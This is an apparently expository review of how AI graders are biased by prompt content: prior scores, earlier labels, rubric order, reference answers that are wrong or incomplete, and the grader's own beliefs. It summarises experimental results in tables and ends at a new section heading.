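Kapetanovic and colleagues measured accuracy on their 441 messages, which humans had labelled compliant, drifting or prohibited. The messages came from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. An older classifier built on Llama-3-8B had got 219 right and 222 wrong.

GPT-4.1 classified all of them again, with and without an earlier label in the prompt. For the 222 errors, the earlier label was the wrong one the classifier had actually given. For the 219 correct cases, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier label. The table converts their percentages into counts.

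| Cases | Earlier label | Correct | Same as the earlier wrong label | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 original errors | Hidden | 48 | 146 | 28 |
| 222 original errors | Shown | 25 | 181 | 16 |
| 219 originally correct | Hidden | 167 | 25 | 27 |
| 219 originally correct | Shown | 150 | 41 | 28 |

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62 percent of the errors in the first group without the label and 11.26 percent with it. In the other group, showing the label lowered accuracy from 76.26 to 68.49 percent. Telling GPT-4.1 only that the item was a revision did no harm in the first group, where the model corrected 22.97 percent of the errors.

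In the second group, almost all of GPT-4.1's new mistakes matched the label planted in the prompt. The model gave 17 fewer correct answers, 16 more that matched the planted label, and one more answer of any other kind. If the metadata had simply made it careless or suspicious, the extra mistakes should have been spread over both wrong labels.

The classifier's real mistakes influenced GPT-4.1 much more than the planted ones. GPT-4.1's blind answer differed from the classifier's real mistake in 76 cases, and showing it the mistake produced a net 35 more matches. Its blind answer differed from the planted label in 194 cases, but showing it the label produced only 16 more. This is probably because a real classifier's mistakes tend to be plausible, whereas a random wrong label is often absurd. Chapman and Johnson similarly observed that an anchor has the most effect when it could be the answer.

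However, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the classifier in 146 of 222 cases even when it hadn't seen the classifier's label.

Every earlier label in this experiment was wrong, so the experiment can't show what happens when a pipeline passes on its real labels, about half of which were right. Without seeing the earlier labels, GPT-4.1 was correct in 215 of the 441 cases, almost exactly as often as the old classifier, so giving the classifier's labels some weight was reasonable. The classifier's real mistakes changed GPT-4.1's answer in 35 of every 76 cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. If correct labels had been equally persuasive, they would have fixed about 24 of the 52 errors it made without labels in the second group, roughly cancelling out the 23 corrections lost in the first.

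On that assumption, showing the real labels would have left overall accuracy about the same. But a company that runs a second classifier to catch the first one's mistakes would have caught 25 of them instead of 48.

### A low number or a sign of failure?

A prior score of 2 could lower the next grade because the number is low or because it shows that an earlier version failed. If the number matters, a prior score of 3.9 should lower the grade less than a prior score of 1 would, but if only the failure matters, both should lower it by about the same amount.

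Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the prior score on one piece of creative writing. GPT-4.1 gave it an average of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 when told it was a revision, and 4.36 with the full metadata. They also recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each digit as it wrote the score. Without metadata, the probability was 93 percent for a 5 and 7 percent for a 4. With the full metadata, a 4 was practically certain. Changing the prior score from 1 to 2, 3 or 3.9 barely changed these probabilities further, a pattern the researchers call threshold-like. The second explanation predicts this pattern, although the researchers don't claim to know what caused the shift.

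The digit probabilities are too coarse to settle the question because they cover only the first digit of the score, and the average of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 was also using decimals. Suppose the revision note lowered the grade to 4.80, and GPT-4.1 then averaged that with the prior score, which got a weight of 0.19. Its grades for the four prior scores would be 4.08, 4.27, 4.46 and 4.63, which average 4.36, as in the experiment. The grade would rise by more than half a point across the four prior scores, but its first digit would always be 4.

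The researchers ran similar probes on three Llama models, but the results add little. The smallest model showed a weaker version of the pattern. The other two barely changed their scores, so there was no shift to explain.

For one summarization answer, the researchers measured how the grade itself varied with the prior score. GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.267 for each additional point, an anchoring index of about 0.27, somewhat below the 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The blind grade was 4.245, and the four prior scores averaged 2.475, which is 1.77 lower. At 0.267 per point, that difference would lower the grade by 0.47 on average, and the actual drop was 0.43. A pull towards the prior score is therefore enough to explain the whole drop for this answer, without a separate reaction to failure.

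The same answer also provides evidence for the other side. When the prompt included a warning to disregard the metadata, the grade no longer varied with the size of the prior score but still dropped by 0.46, so something other than the size of the number must have lowered it. Probably both effects exist and their mix depends on the wording. But the evidence on how grades respond to the size of a prior score comes from one model and one or two texts, and the compliance data favor a pull towards the anchor's content, because GPT-4.1 moved to the particular label it saw.

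### Two missing controls

Two additional conditions would separate these explanations much better.

One control is to put an irrelevant number in the same template. Compared with the revision note, the full metadata block added an attempt number and a prior score and used a different layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute the extra shift to the score alone. A developer could replace the prior score with something like a ticket number of 2.7 and keep everything else the same. If grades still fell, the cause would be the layout, the attempt number or the presence of a low number.

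Irrelevant numbers can affect models, at least in tasks other than grading. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test in which Jev, an AI decision model, chose a sentence for a shoplifting case. A single line before the case gave the total of two dice, and changing that total changed the average sentence Jev chose.

The other missing condition is a prior score above the pass mark. The researchers left out such scores because, in the workflow they had in mind, an answer that passes isn't graded again. That makes sense for studying that workflow, but it means every prior score was also a failing grade. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an answer that would score 4.2 if graded blind.

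| Added to the prompt | If the prior score's value pulls | If failure lowers grades | If any metadata lowers grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior score of 2.0 | Large drop | Drop | Drop |
| Prior score of 3.9 | Small drop | Drop | Drop |
| Prior score of 4.8 | Rise | No drop | Drop |
| Ticket number of 2.0 | No change | No change | Drop |

The answers would have to be of middling quality, because a text that already gets 5.00 can't rise.

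*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) tested both high and low anchors. Six small models rated the visual appeal of 700 street photographs from 0 to 10, with a rating between 0 and 10 printed on each picture. Scores moved in both directions, so the effect can't be only a reaction to bad news. MiniCPM-V-4 lowered its ratings by an average of 1.93 when the printed number was 0 and raised them by 1.04 when it was 8. Qwen3-VL-8B, when asked for a score without reasoning first, copied the number whenever it was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

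The printed text read "Rate this image as 8/10", so a model that complies may be following an instruction rather than drifting towards an anchor. Shalankin therefore tried other wordings on three of the models. The wording closest to a prior score, "Another person rated this 8/10", generally had the weakest effect, though still a significant one. On Gemma-4-E4B, for example, a 2 from another person lowered ratings by 0.28, while the plain label "Score: 2/10" lowered them by 0.57. If text graders behave the same way, a prior score with a named source might pull their scores less than one that appears as a bare field, which is how Kapetanovic and colleagues presented theirs.

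### From one criterion to the next

An earlier score can also come from the same evaluation. When a grader rates an answer on several criteria in one reply, each score is in its context when it writes the next.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara studied whether earlier scores influence later ones in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts rating the same kind of summaries.

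A correlation that high is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the first score caused the second. GPT-4 may have based both scores on one general impression of each summary, which psychologists call a halo effect. The scores would then correlate even if GPT-4 had given them in separate replies.

A second experiment by the same researchers deals with this better. They kept the four criteria but changed the position of coherence, then measured how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with experts' scores. The rank correlation was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. A general impression shouldn't depend on the order of the questions, so this decline is a sign that earlier scores were interfering, though it is small and much less dramatic than the 0.979.

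More recent work suggests it is too early to conclude that AI graders are more prone to halo than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, points out that raw correlations between criteria mostly reflect real ability, since people who organize an essay well often write good sentences too. The study adjusted for this and found clearly more halo in AI graders than in one group of trained human raters, and about as much as in another. The estimates also depended heavily on the statistical method. The same human raters' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers calibrated their scores separately, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they calibrated them together with the AI graders' scores.

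*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a cleaner test that needs no human comparison. The grader judges a criterion by itself in one call and with the rest of the rubric in another. An ideal grader would give the same verdict both times. Any systematic difference is interference, though it could come from reading the other criteria or from having already scored them. To isolate the effect of earlier scores, a developer could show the whole rubric in both calls and vary only the scores already filled in.

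Some evaluators already accept extra expense to avoid this risk. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), each AI grader judges one criterion at a time, partly because of the findings by Stureborg and colleagues. The graders include GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Numerical anchoring outside grading

Researchers have tested language models for numerical anchoring more often with trivia than with grading. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 100 questions and put them to eleven models. Sixty questions followed the wheel-of-fortune procedure, in which a model might first say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimate how many it has. The other 40 each came after an irrelevant remark. For example, a question about a pelican's weight followed a statement that a slot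 machine had stopped on 114.

The models answered each question up to 100 times per condition. For the first kind, Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the anchoring index was above 0.4. Across both kinds, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22 percent for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode to about 61 percent for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. Irrelevant remarks usually had less effect than comparisons. GPT-4o, for example, was anchored on 37 percent of the comparison questions and 13 percent of those with irrelevant remarks.

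The figures for irrelevant remarks are hard to interpret because the researchers counted any significant change that averaged more than 20 percent, in either direction. Some of those changes may have been away from the number.

These scores are also a poor guide to how a model will grade. Three models took part both in this study and in the prior-score experiment:

| Model | Trivia questions anchored | Change in grade with a prior score |
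|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | −0.233 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | −0.009 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | −0.269 |

DeepSeek-R1 was the least anchored on trivia questions but its scores shifted the most when it graded, while Llama-3.1-8B was anchored on a third of the trivia questions and its scores hardly shifted. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a developer can't choose a grader by how well it resists anchoring on trivia.

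Part of the difficulty is that an earlier score is a plausible answer, while many laboratory anchors aren't. AnchorBench, which Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues published in August 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests anchors that enter the prompt in different ways, as Jhang (2026) notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The results with plausible anchors are the relevant ones for graders.

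### Where anchors act inside a model

Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to look for where in a network an anchor takes effect. They run a prompt normally, then run a corrupted version that changes the model's answer. In a third run, they use the corrupted prompt but restore the original internal values for one word at one layer. If the original answer comes back, that word and layer held the information needed to produce it.

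Huang and colleagues did this on ten questions with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens while the model is still combining neighboring words, before it works out the prompt's overall meaning.

That conclusion may go too far. A model passes information between words as it moves through its layers, so by the middle of the network the anchor's influence may already have moved elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers averaged their results over most of the other words, which could easily hide a strong effect at one of them. They found where the model reads the anchor, but it is less certain where the model uses it to choose an answer.

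Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found that anchors shift the whole distribution of answers a model might give, not only the most likely one. GPT-4.1's digit probabilities on the creative writing text are an example from grading.

A model's confidence also seems to affect how susceptible it is to anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and that unsure models remain susceptible even when they are right. If this holds for grading, a grader that ignores earlier scores isn't necessarily a good one. But confidence doesn't always prevent anchoring. GPT-4.1 gave a score of 5 a 93 percent probability for the creative writing text, then switched to a different score once the metadata was added.

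### Evidence on 2026 models

All eight graders in the prior-score experiment date from 2024 or 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from estimation tasks, where the strongest of these models seem to ignore openly irrelevant numbers.

Jhang asked several models 50 factual questions with numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang told the models in one version of the prompt that the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in another that it came from a reliable source. With the random-number wording, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices on average, and gpt-oss-120b had an index of about 0.04. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95, which means it nearly copied the anchor despite being told it was random.

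These figures may be low partly because of the models' prior knowledge. In Jhang's preliminary screening, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions for a strict test of anchoring, since a model that can answer a question doesn't need a hint. Prior knowledge can make a large difference. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general knowledge questions, but its index was between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The second result isn't clearly a bias, because the anchor was the model's only evidence about a quantity that doesn't exist.

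Grading is in between, because a grader has read the answer and has some idea of how good it is but can't look up the correct score. People anchor substantially in that situation, with an index of about 0.49 in the human research that the paper uses for comparison. The paper didn't include any questions on which gpt-oss-120B had partial knowledge, so it doesn't show how the model would behave there.

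Other 2026 work is less encouraging. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for several human biases, and anchoring was the only one that, on average, went in the human direction in every model. More reasoning did not reduce it. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested a task closer to grading, finding language errors in short passages, and a number in the prompt changed how many errors the models reported. Seeing how many faults an earlier reviewer found could affect a grader in the same way, before it chooses a score.

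A developer could repeat the prior-score experiment on a current grader with 8,000 calls, about a third of the number Kapetanovic and colleagues made for each model. The grader would score each of 20 middling answers 100 times under each of four conditions: no metadata, an irrelevant number, a failing prior score and a passing prior score.

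## Whether reference answers inform grades or distort them

A reference answer can inform a grader as well as mislead it, while a random prior score can only mislead. Researchers usually check which has happened by comparing the grades with human judgments. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reference helped if the people relied on the same reference.

### What a reference is worth

The eleven graders that Shi and colleagues tested agreed with people more often when given reference answers, but part of the 6.8-point gain came from better instructions. The table shows how often the graders preferred the same answer as people did, averaged over five datasets.

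| Instructions to the grader | Reference shown | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | No | 72.3% |
| Improved prompt | No | 73.7% |
| Standard prompt with a reference added | Yes | 74.0% |
| Pick the answer more like the reference | Yes | 77.7% |
| Improved prompt that explains how to use the reference | Yes | 79.1% |

The 77.7 percent is surprisingly high, since telling a grader to pick whichever answer is more like the reference is close to telling it to anchor. That prompt still beat both prompts without a reference. Judging by similarity can work when a stronger model wrote the reference, as GPT-4o did here.

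Weak graders benefited most from references. With the improved prompts, a reference raised Mistral-7B's agreement from 61.2 to 69.6 percent, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6 to 85.9 percent. Qwen-2.5-14B's agreement fell slightly. This fits the rule that judges should give outside evidence more weight when their own reading is less reliable.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested more directly whether references fill gaps in a grader's knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then graded the same responses as correct or incorrect. Because these five had answered the questions themselves, the researchers knew which ones each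 grader could answer correctly.

They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, an expert's reference raised its kappa from 0.46 to 0.59. On questions it had got wrong, the reference raised its kappa from 0.16, only slightly above chance, to 0.81. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, did better with references than GPT-4o did without them.

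However, the human experts had the same references, so they and the graders may have agreed partly because they followed the same text. Another comparison suggests this wasn't the main reason. For questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers also used its answers as references. The graders' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with the experts' answers. About two thirds of the gain remained when the graders used a correct reference that the human experts hadn't worked from.

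### References with a score attached

Li and colleagues studied reference answers that come with a score, which give the grader both an example and a number on its own scale. They compared scores given without a reference to scores given with a reference worth 5 out of 5. On BiGGen Bench, one of their two sets of responses with human scores, the reference changed 45.5 percent of GPT-4o's scores, and the average change across all responses was 0.56 points. Listing the rubric's scores from 5 down to 1 changed only 23.6 percent.

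Yet the full-mark reference also produced some of the best agreement with human scores. Adding a full-mark reference and taking a majority vote over three runs raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with people from 0.57 to 0.60 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.55 to 0.63 on the other set, FLASK. The voting may explain some of the improvement, but a reference that only distorted grades would have lowered the correlations.

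Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write worse references, answers that deserved scores from 1 to 4, and each model checked the other's work. When the prompt included one of these references, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give the response they were grading a score similar to the reference's.

A reference answer marked 2 helps a grader calibrate by showing how bad an answer must be to get a 2. A grader that uses it this way will give a better response a higher score. The grader is anchored if it gives too many responses a 2 because that number is in the prompt. Both effects can occur together, as they may have in DeepSeek-V3. References generally improved its rank correlation with human graders, but references with low scores also pulled its scores towards theirs.

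A rank correlation can miss a pull like this. Suppose three answers deserve 2, 4 and 5, and a reference marked 2 pulls each score halfway towards 2. The scores become 2, 3 and 3.5. Their order hasn't changed, so the rank correlation is still perfect. A developer can still pick out the best answer, but if the pass mark is 4, two answers that should pass now fail.

A full-mark reference seems to distort grades less than a lower-scored one. Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of all responses a 5, and seeing an excellent answer may have helped it identify what the other responses lacked. But the full-mark references came with the benchmarks, while language models wrote the lower-scored ones, so the references differed in both text and score. Attaching a score of 3 to a full-mark reference would show how much of the effect comes from the score alone.

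A scored example can come from a different question than the one being graded. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) gave GPT-5.4 an example of this kind before it scored four responses to each question from 1 to 10. They counted a success only if the right response got the highest score with no ties. The table shows the success rate for 1,753 questions.

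| Example in the prompt | One run | Average of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good response, same category | 72.4% | |
| A good response, different category | 72.4% | |
| A bad response, same category | 73.8% | 81.7% |

The gains are small, and the margin of error for the baseline is 2.1 points. An example from another category worked as well as one from the same category, which suggests that the example helped the model use the scale more consistently but taught it little about the subject. Averaging eight runs also makes the scores more consistent, so the example added almost nothing when runs were averaged.

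This design can't show whether the example anchored the scores. GPT-5.4 scored all four responses to a question with the same example, so if the example lowered every score by a point, the winner would not change. The result is reassuring for picking the best response but gives little evidence on whether a scored example is safe when each score has to be right.

Developers can also check a grader's scale without putting a scored example in the prompt. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives three AI graders the case, a reference solution and an essay. It also has them grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A grader that gives the second or third a high mark is probably rewarding legal style. But these controls don't test whether a grader marks down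 a sound essay that argues differently from the reference.

### Grading against a wrong reference

Some reference answers are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references for 40 questions and found that 15 were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones on purpose. Each question had a correct and a wrong reference, and an answer to match each, which makes four pairings. Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the Sun:

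| Reference | Answer to grade | Verdict if the grader follows the reference | Verdict if the grader follows its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Mercury | Correct | Correct |
| Mercury | Venus | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Venus | Venus | Correct | Incorrect |
| Venus | Mercury | Incorrect | Correct |

Only the two pairings with the wrong reference show which source the grader trusts. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference, and kept only wrong references that all thirteen of their graders had recognized as wrong. Some were random answers of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. These are the results for SciQ, a set of science questions:

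| Grader | Accuracy with correct reference | Accuracy with random wrong reference | Change (points) | Change with plausible wrong reference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | −59.8 | −13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | −57.6 | −15.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | −49.3 | −19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | −48.7 | −22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | −13.8 | −3.5 |
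| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | −2.3 | −1.3 |

A grader that rejected every answer would still score 50 percent, because half of the answers don't match the reference. Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.2 percent, so it must have accepted at least 27.6 percent of the true answers, even though they contradicted the reference. That minimum assumes it rejected every answer that matched the wrong reference. Accuracy fell especially sharply for answers that matched the wrong reference, which graders often rejected.

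This failure is the reverse of anchoring, because these graders moved too little towards the reference even though their instructions made it the standard. Their own knowledge acted rather like an anchor, but it didn't come from the prompt, so removing information from the prompt wouldn't get rid of it.

Bigger models weren't reliably better at following the reference. On SciQ, accuracy fell by 49.3 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and by even more for Qwen-2.5-72B. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B was much better at following the reference than the ordinary version.

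### Whether obeying a wrong reference is correct grading

Lee and colleagues argue that a grader should follow the reference even when the grader disagrees with it. The developer has defined what counts as correct, and may have good reasons that the grader can't see. For instance, a grader model trained before an election might reject the name of the new president. Some benchmarks also use deliberately false premises to test whether a system can reason from them.

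On the other hand, developers usually want to know whether an answer is true. One example in the study replaces the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon in the reference answer with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A human examiner who found that in an answer key would assume it was a mistake, and would be right not to fail students who wrote Buffon.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave graders wrong references and found a few cases where the grader noticed the error, overruled the reference and graded the response correctly. They scored verdicts against the human experts' judgments, so this counted as a success, while Lee and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. Most of the cases in which graders accepted a response despite a wrong reference were less impressive, often because the grader had wrongly claimed that the response matched the reference.

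Deferring to a reference answer makes grades more accurate if the reference is wrong less often than the grader. Suppose a grader would answer 80 percent of questions correctly, 5 percent of references are wrong, the two kinds of error are independent, and two wrong answers never match. The grader and the reference then disagree on 24 percent of questions. The reference is right in 79 percent of those disagreements and the grader in 17 percent, so the grader should defer.

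Suppose that 37.5 percent of the references are wrong, the share of faulty ones that Krumdick and colleagues found in MT-Bench. This slightly overstates MT-Bench's error rate, since some of its faulty references had the right final answer. The grader and the reference would then disagree on half of the questions, and the grader would be right in 60 percent of those cases and the reference in 25 percent. Under these assumptions, a grader should defer to the references whenever they are wrong less often than the grader is.

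A grader has no information about how often the references are wrong, so the developer can ask for two verdicts, one on whether the answer matches the reference and one on whether the reference looks right. A person can then check the cases where the grader disagrees with the reference. The worst arrangement is a single verdict from a grader that sometimes overrules the reference without reporting it, because the developer will think that every grade uses the same standard.

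### References that leave out good answers

A reference can be correct and still mislead a grader if other answers are also correct. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 624 answers to open-ended questions. An AI grader that compared them with lists of accepted answers rejected 66 correct answers and accepted only 5 wrong ones. Most of those 66 rejections involved incomplete lists.

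They found the same imbalance in EVOUNA, an existing set of answers with labels based on references. They had annotators look up the facts without seeing the references, and estimated that about 30 percent of the answers labeled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4 percent of those labeled correct are wrong.

Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader wrongly rejected 10.8 percent of answers and wrongly accepted 0.9 percent. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer. The human raters also had the official answer, so they must have used it more flexibly.

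These strict errors aren't necessarily anchoring. If a grader's only task is to check for a match, rejecting an answer that isn't on the list is what the developer asked for. In that case, the developer makes the mistake by treating the result as a measure of truth.

Grading correct answers as wrong can also affect decisions based on the grades. Feng and colleagues used grades to choose a rule for adjusting a model's stated confidence, then accepted only answers whose adjusted confidence was above a threshold. They graded by exact matching, which is even stricter than an AI grader and rejected 48 of 115 correct answers. At a threshold of 0.8, they accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 with the chosen rules than with the unadjusted confidence, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the loss of overall accuracy was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

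The imbalance suggests that a grader should treat a match as strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch as weak evidence that it is wrong. Feng and colleagues built a grader that works this way. It usually accepts a match immediately, and otherwise looks up facts about the question. Its average strict error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.198 for the best ordinary AI grader, but its lenient error was higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.027. The method is therefore less suitable where accepting a wrong answer is harmful, as it might be in medicine.

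References are least complete for tasks with many good answers, such as summarizing. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked AI graders to find errors in summaries of news articles. When graders could see the article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82 percent of that improvement, presumably because graders mistook differences between the two summaries for errors. Graders given the reference but not the article did no better than those given only the summary they were grading.

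The same researchers found that references helped on questions with a single answer. This fits early results in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024), where Llama-3.1-70B used references to grade GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions, and its grades had a kappa of 0.93 with human annotators' grades.

Instructions can make the problem worse. The most successful prompt that Shi and colleagues tested includes the advice that "Extraneous content in an output" that goes beyond the reference "should be discouraged". This probably helps against padding, and the prompt worked well on average. But a grader who followed the advice literally would mark down a response for making a good point that GPT-4o had missed.

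### Proofs that differ from the model solution

Mathematical proofs combine both situations. A proof is either valid or not, so a reference can expose a real error, but most theorems have several valid proofs.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares grading with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme, on a scale from 0 to 7. Without them, the grader gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. Adding them raised its grades for strong proofs by 0.8 points. A simple pull towards one score can't explain this, because it would have brought the grades of weak and strong proofs closer together, and they moved apart. The reference must have helped the grader identify the good proofs. Of the 20 proofs whose two grades differed most, 80 percent were well presented but had a fundamental logical error.

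Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had 14 models grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. Giving the models a reference solution and marking scheme raised their agreement with human graders by 0.06 on average, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. The best model reached 0.53 without this material and no model reached 0.70 with it, while two human experts had an agreement of 0.76. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with the material, because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

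Ospanov and colleagues created the flawed solutions by inserting errors into the reference solutions. This makes the right grade clearer, but nearly every solution then follows the reference's method, so the test can't show how graders score a valid proof that uses a different one.

A grader may instead give a bad proof credit for resembling the reference. In a separate test on machine-made proofs with inserted errors, Qwen3.5-9B's grades were 3.23 points too high on average with the reference and marking scheme, and 0.63 too high without them. Qwen3.5-27B's were 1.54 too high with them and 3.40 too low without. Both models gave higher grades when they could see a correct proof that closely resembled the flawed one.

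Developers of proof graders know that unusual proofs are a risk and have written different rules to deal with them. The grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, puts mathematical validity ahead of the marking scheme. If a proof uses a different but valid method, the grader matches each step to the item in the scheme with the same logical role and awards the points for that item.

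*RefGrader* (2025) is stricter, requiring an alternative step to be structurally equivalent to the reference's step, consistent with key facts in the reference solution, and completely justified. An incomplete alternative step earns nothing. This makes the grader less likely to credit plausible nonsense, but someone who leaves a small gap in an original proof could lose all the credit for that step. If the reference solution contains an error, a correct proof could also lose credit for contradicting it.

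Good rules may not be enough, because graders can apply them badly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation* describes a valid coordinate solution that mislabeled one point. The grader then treated every later statement about angles and lines as unjustified.

A better test would use pairs of complete, correct proofs of the same theorem, one that follows the reference and one that doesn't. Both deserve a 7, so any average difference between their grades would measure the reference's effect. The grader should also score both without the reference, in case unfamiliar methods are harder for it to check anyway.

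### When belief beats the reference

The graders in Krumdick and colleagues' study followed wrong references much more readily than those in Lee and colleagues' study. When five graders received a worked answer that a person had edited to make it wrong, their average kappa fell from 0.46 to 0.21, because they rejected many correct responses. Even graders that had answered the question correctly themselves were misled, and their kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.22.

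The most likely explanation is that the edited answers were more convincing. They kept the style and most of the reasoning of a professional's worked solution, while Lee and colleagues often supplied only a name or term that made no sense. In their study, too, plausible wrong references usually caused a smaller drop than random ones.

The strength of the grader's belief also affects whether it follows a wrong reference. Lee and colleagues found that graders were more likely to ignore a wrong reference that named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than one that named an obscure person. Elizabeth II is familiar enough that a model can easily rule her out as the answer to a question about football. Graders were also more likely to follow wrong references on questions about facts that change quickly than on questions about stable ones.

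In another test, the researchers took questions on which a grader's answer differed from the dataset's and used the grader's answer as the reference. The grader's accuracy was almost the same with either reference. These graders could apply the dataset's answer even though it contradicted the one they had just given, perhaps because they had been unsure of their own.

On SciQ, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the drop caused by plausible wrong references from 22.0 to 17.8 points but increased the drop caused by random ones from 48.7 to 66.2. Reasoning gave the model more opportunity to detect an absurd reference and reject it. Firmer instructions to use the reference reduced the drop caused by random references to 34.1 points.

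A grader's beliefs also affect grades when there is no reference answer. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate the persuasiveness of 27,756 arguments for different positions on subjective, harmful and factually false claims. The models rated bare assertions that fitted their trained beliefs higher than well-made arguments against them, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. Inflated ratings for claims that fitted those beliefs accounted for 88 percent of the failures. Results were similar for essay grading and debate judging.

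A true claim may be easier to argue persuasively, which would justify some difference in ratings between positions, but not rating a bare assertion above a good argument when the task is to judge rhetoric. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI judges' prior beliefs play a significant role in subjective debates, though it describes its method of measuring those beliefs as relatively weak.

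These experiments suggest that graders follow a reference when their own answer is uncertain or the reference looks credible. They rely on their own judgment when the reference contradicts an answer they would give confidently, or when the task gives them no external standard. The main exceptions are GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which mostly followed even absurd references.

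Checking references matters more when a grader follows them closely. If a reference is wrong, GPT-4o will sometimes ignore it and mark a correct answer as correct, while GPT-5 will nearly always mark that answer wrong. A developer can test a grader by inserting a few dozen references known to be wrong, some absurd and some plausible, and counting how often it follows each kind.

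## Whether stated expectations and stakes shift verdicts

A grader's prompt can change the verdict even if it contains no score or reference answer. It might include an expected result ("the new version should score higher"), the answer's origin or age ("written by an expert in 2025"), or the consequences of the grade ("systems with low scores will be shut down").

Researchers have often tested how AI graders respond to labels of origin, and Gupta and colleagues have tested how they respond to statements about consequences. A literature search found no experiment that told a grader the developer's prediction, although this is probably the easiest cue to reveal by accident. Anyone who writes "check whether our improved model follows instructions better" has stated a prediction, and outside reviewers get a similar cue when they read a developer's conclusions before the evidence.

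### Majority opinion and refined answers

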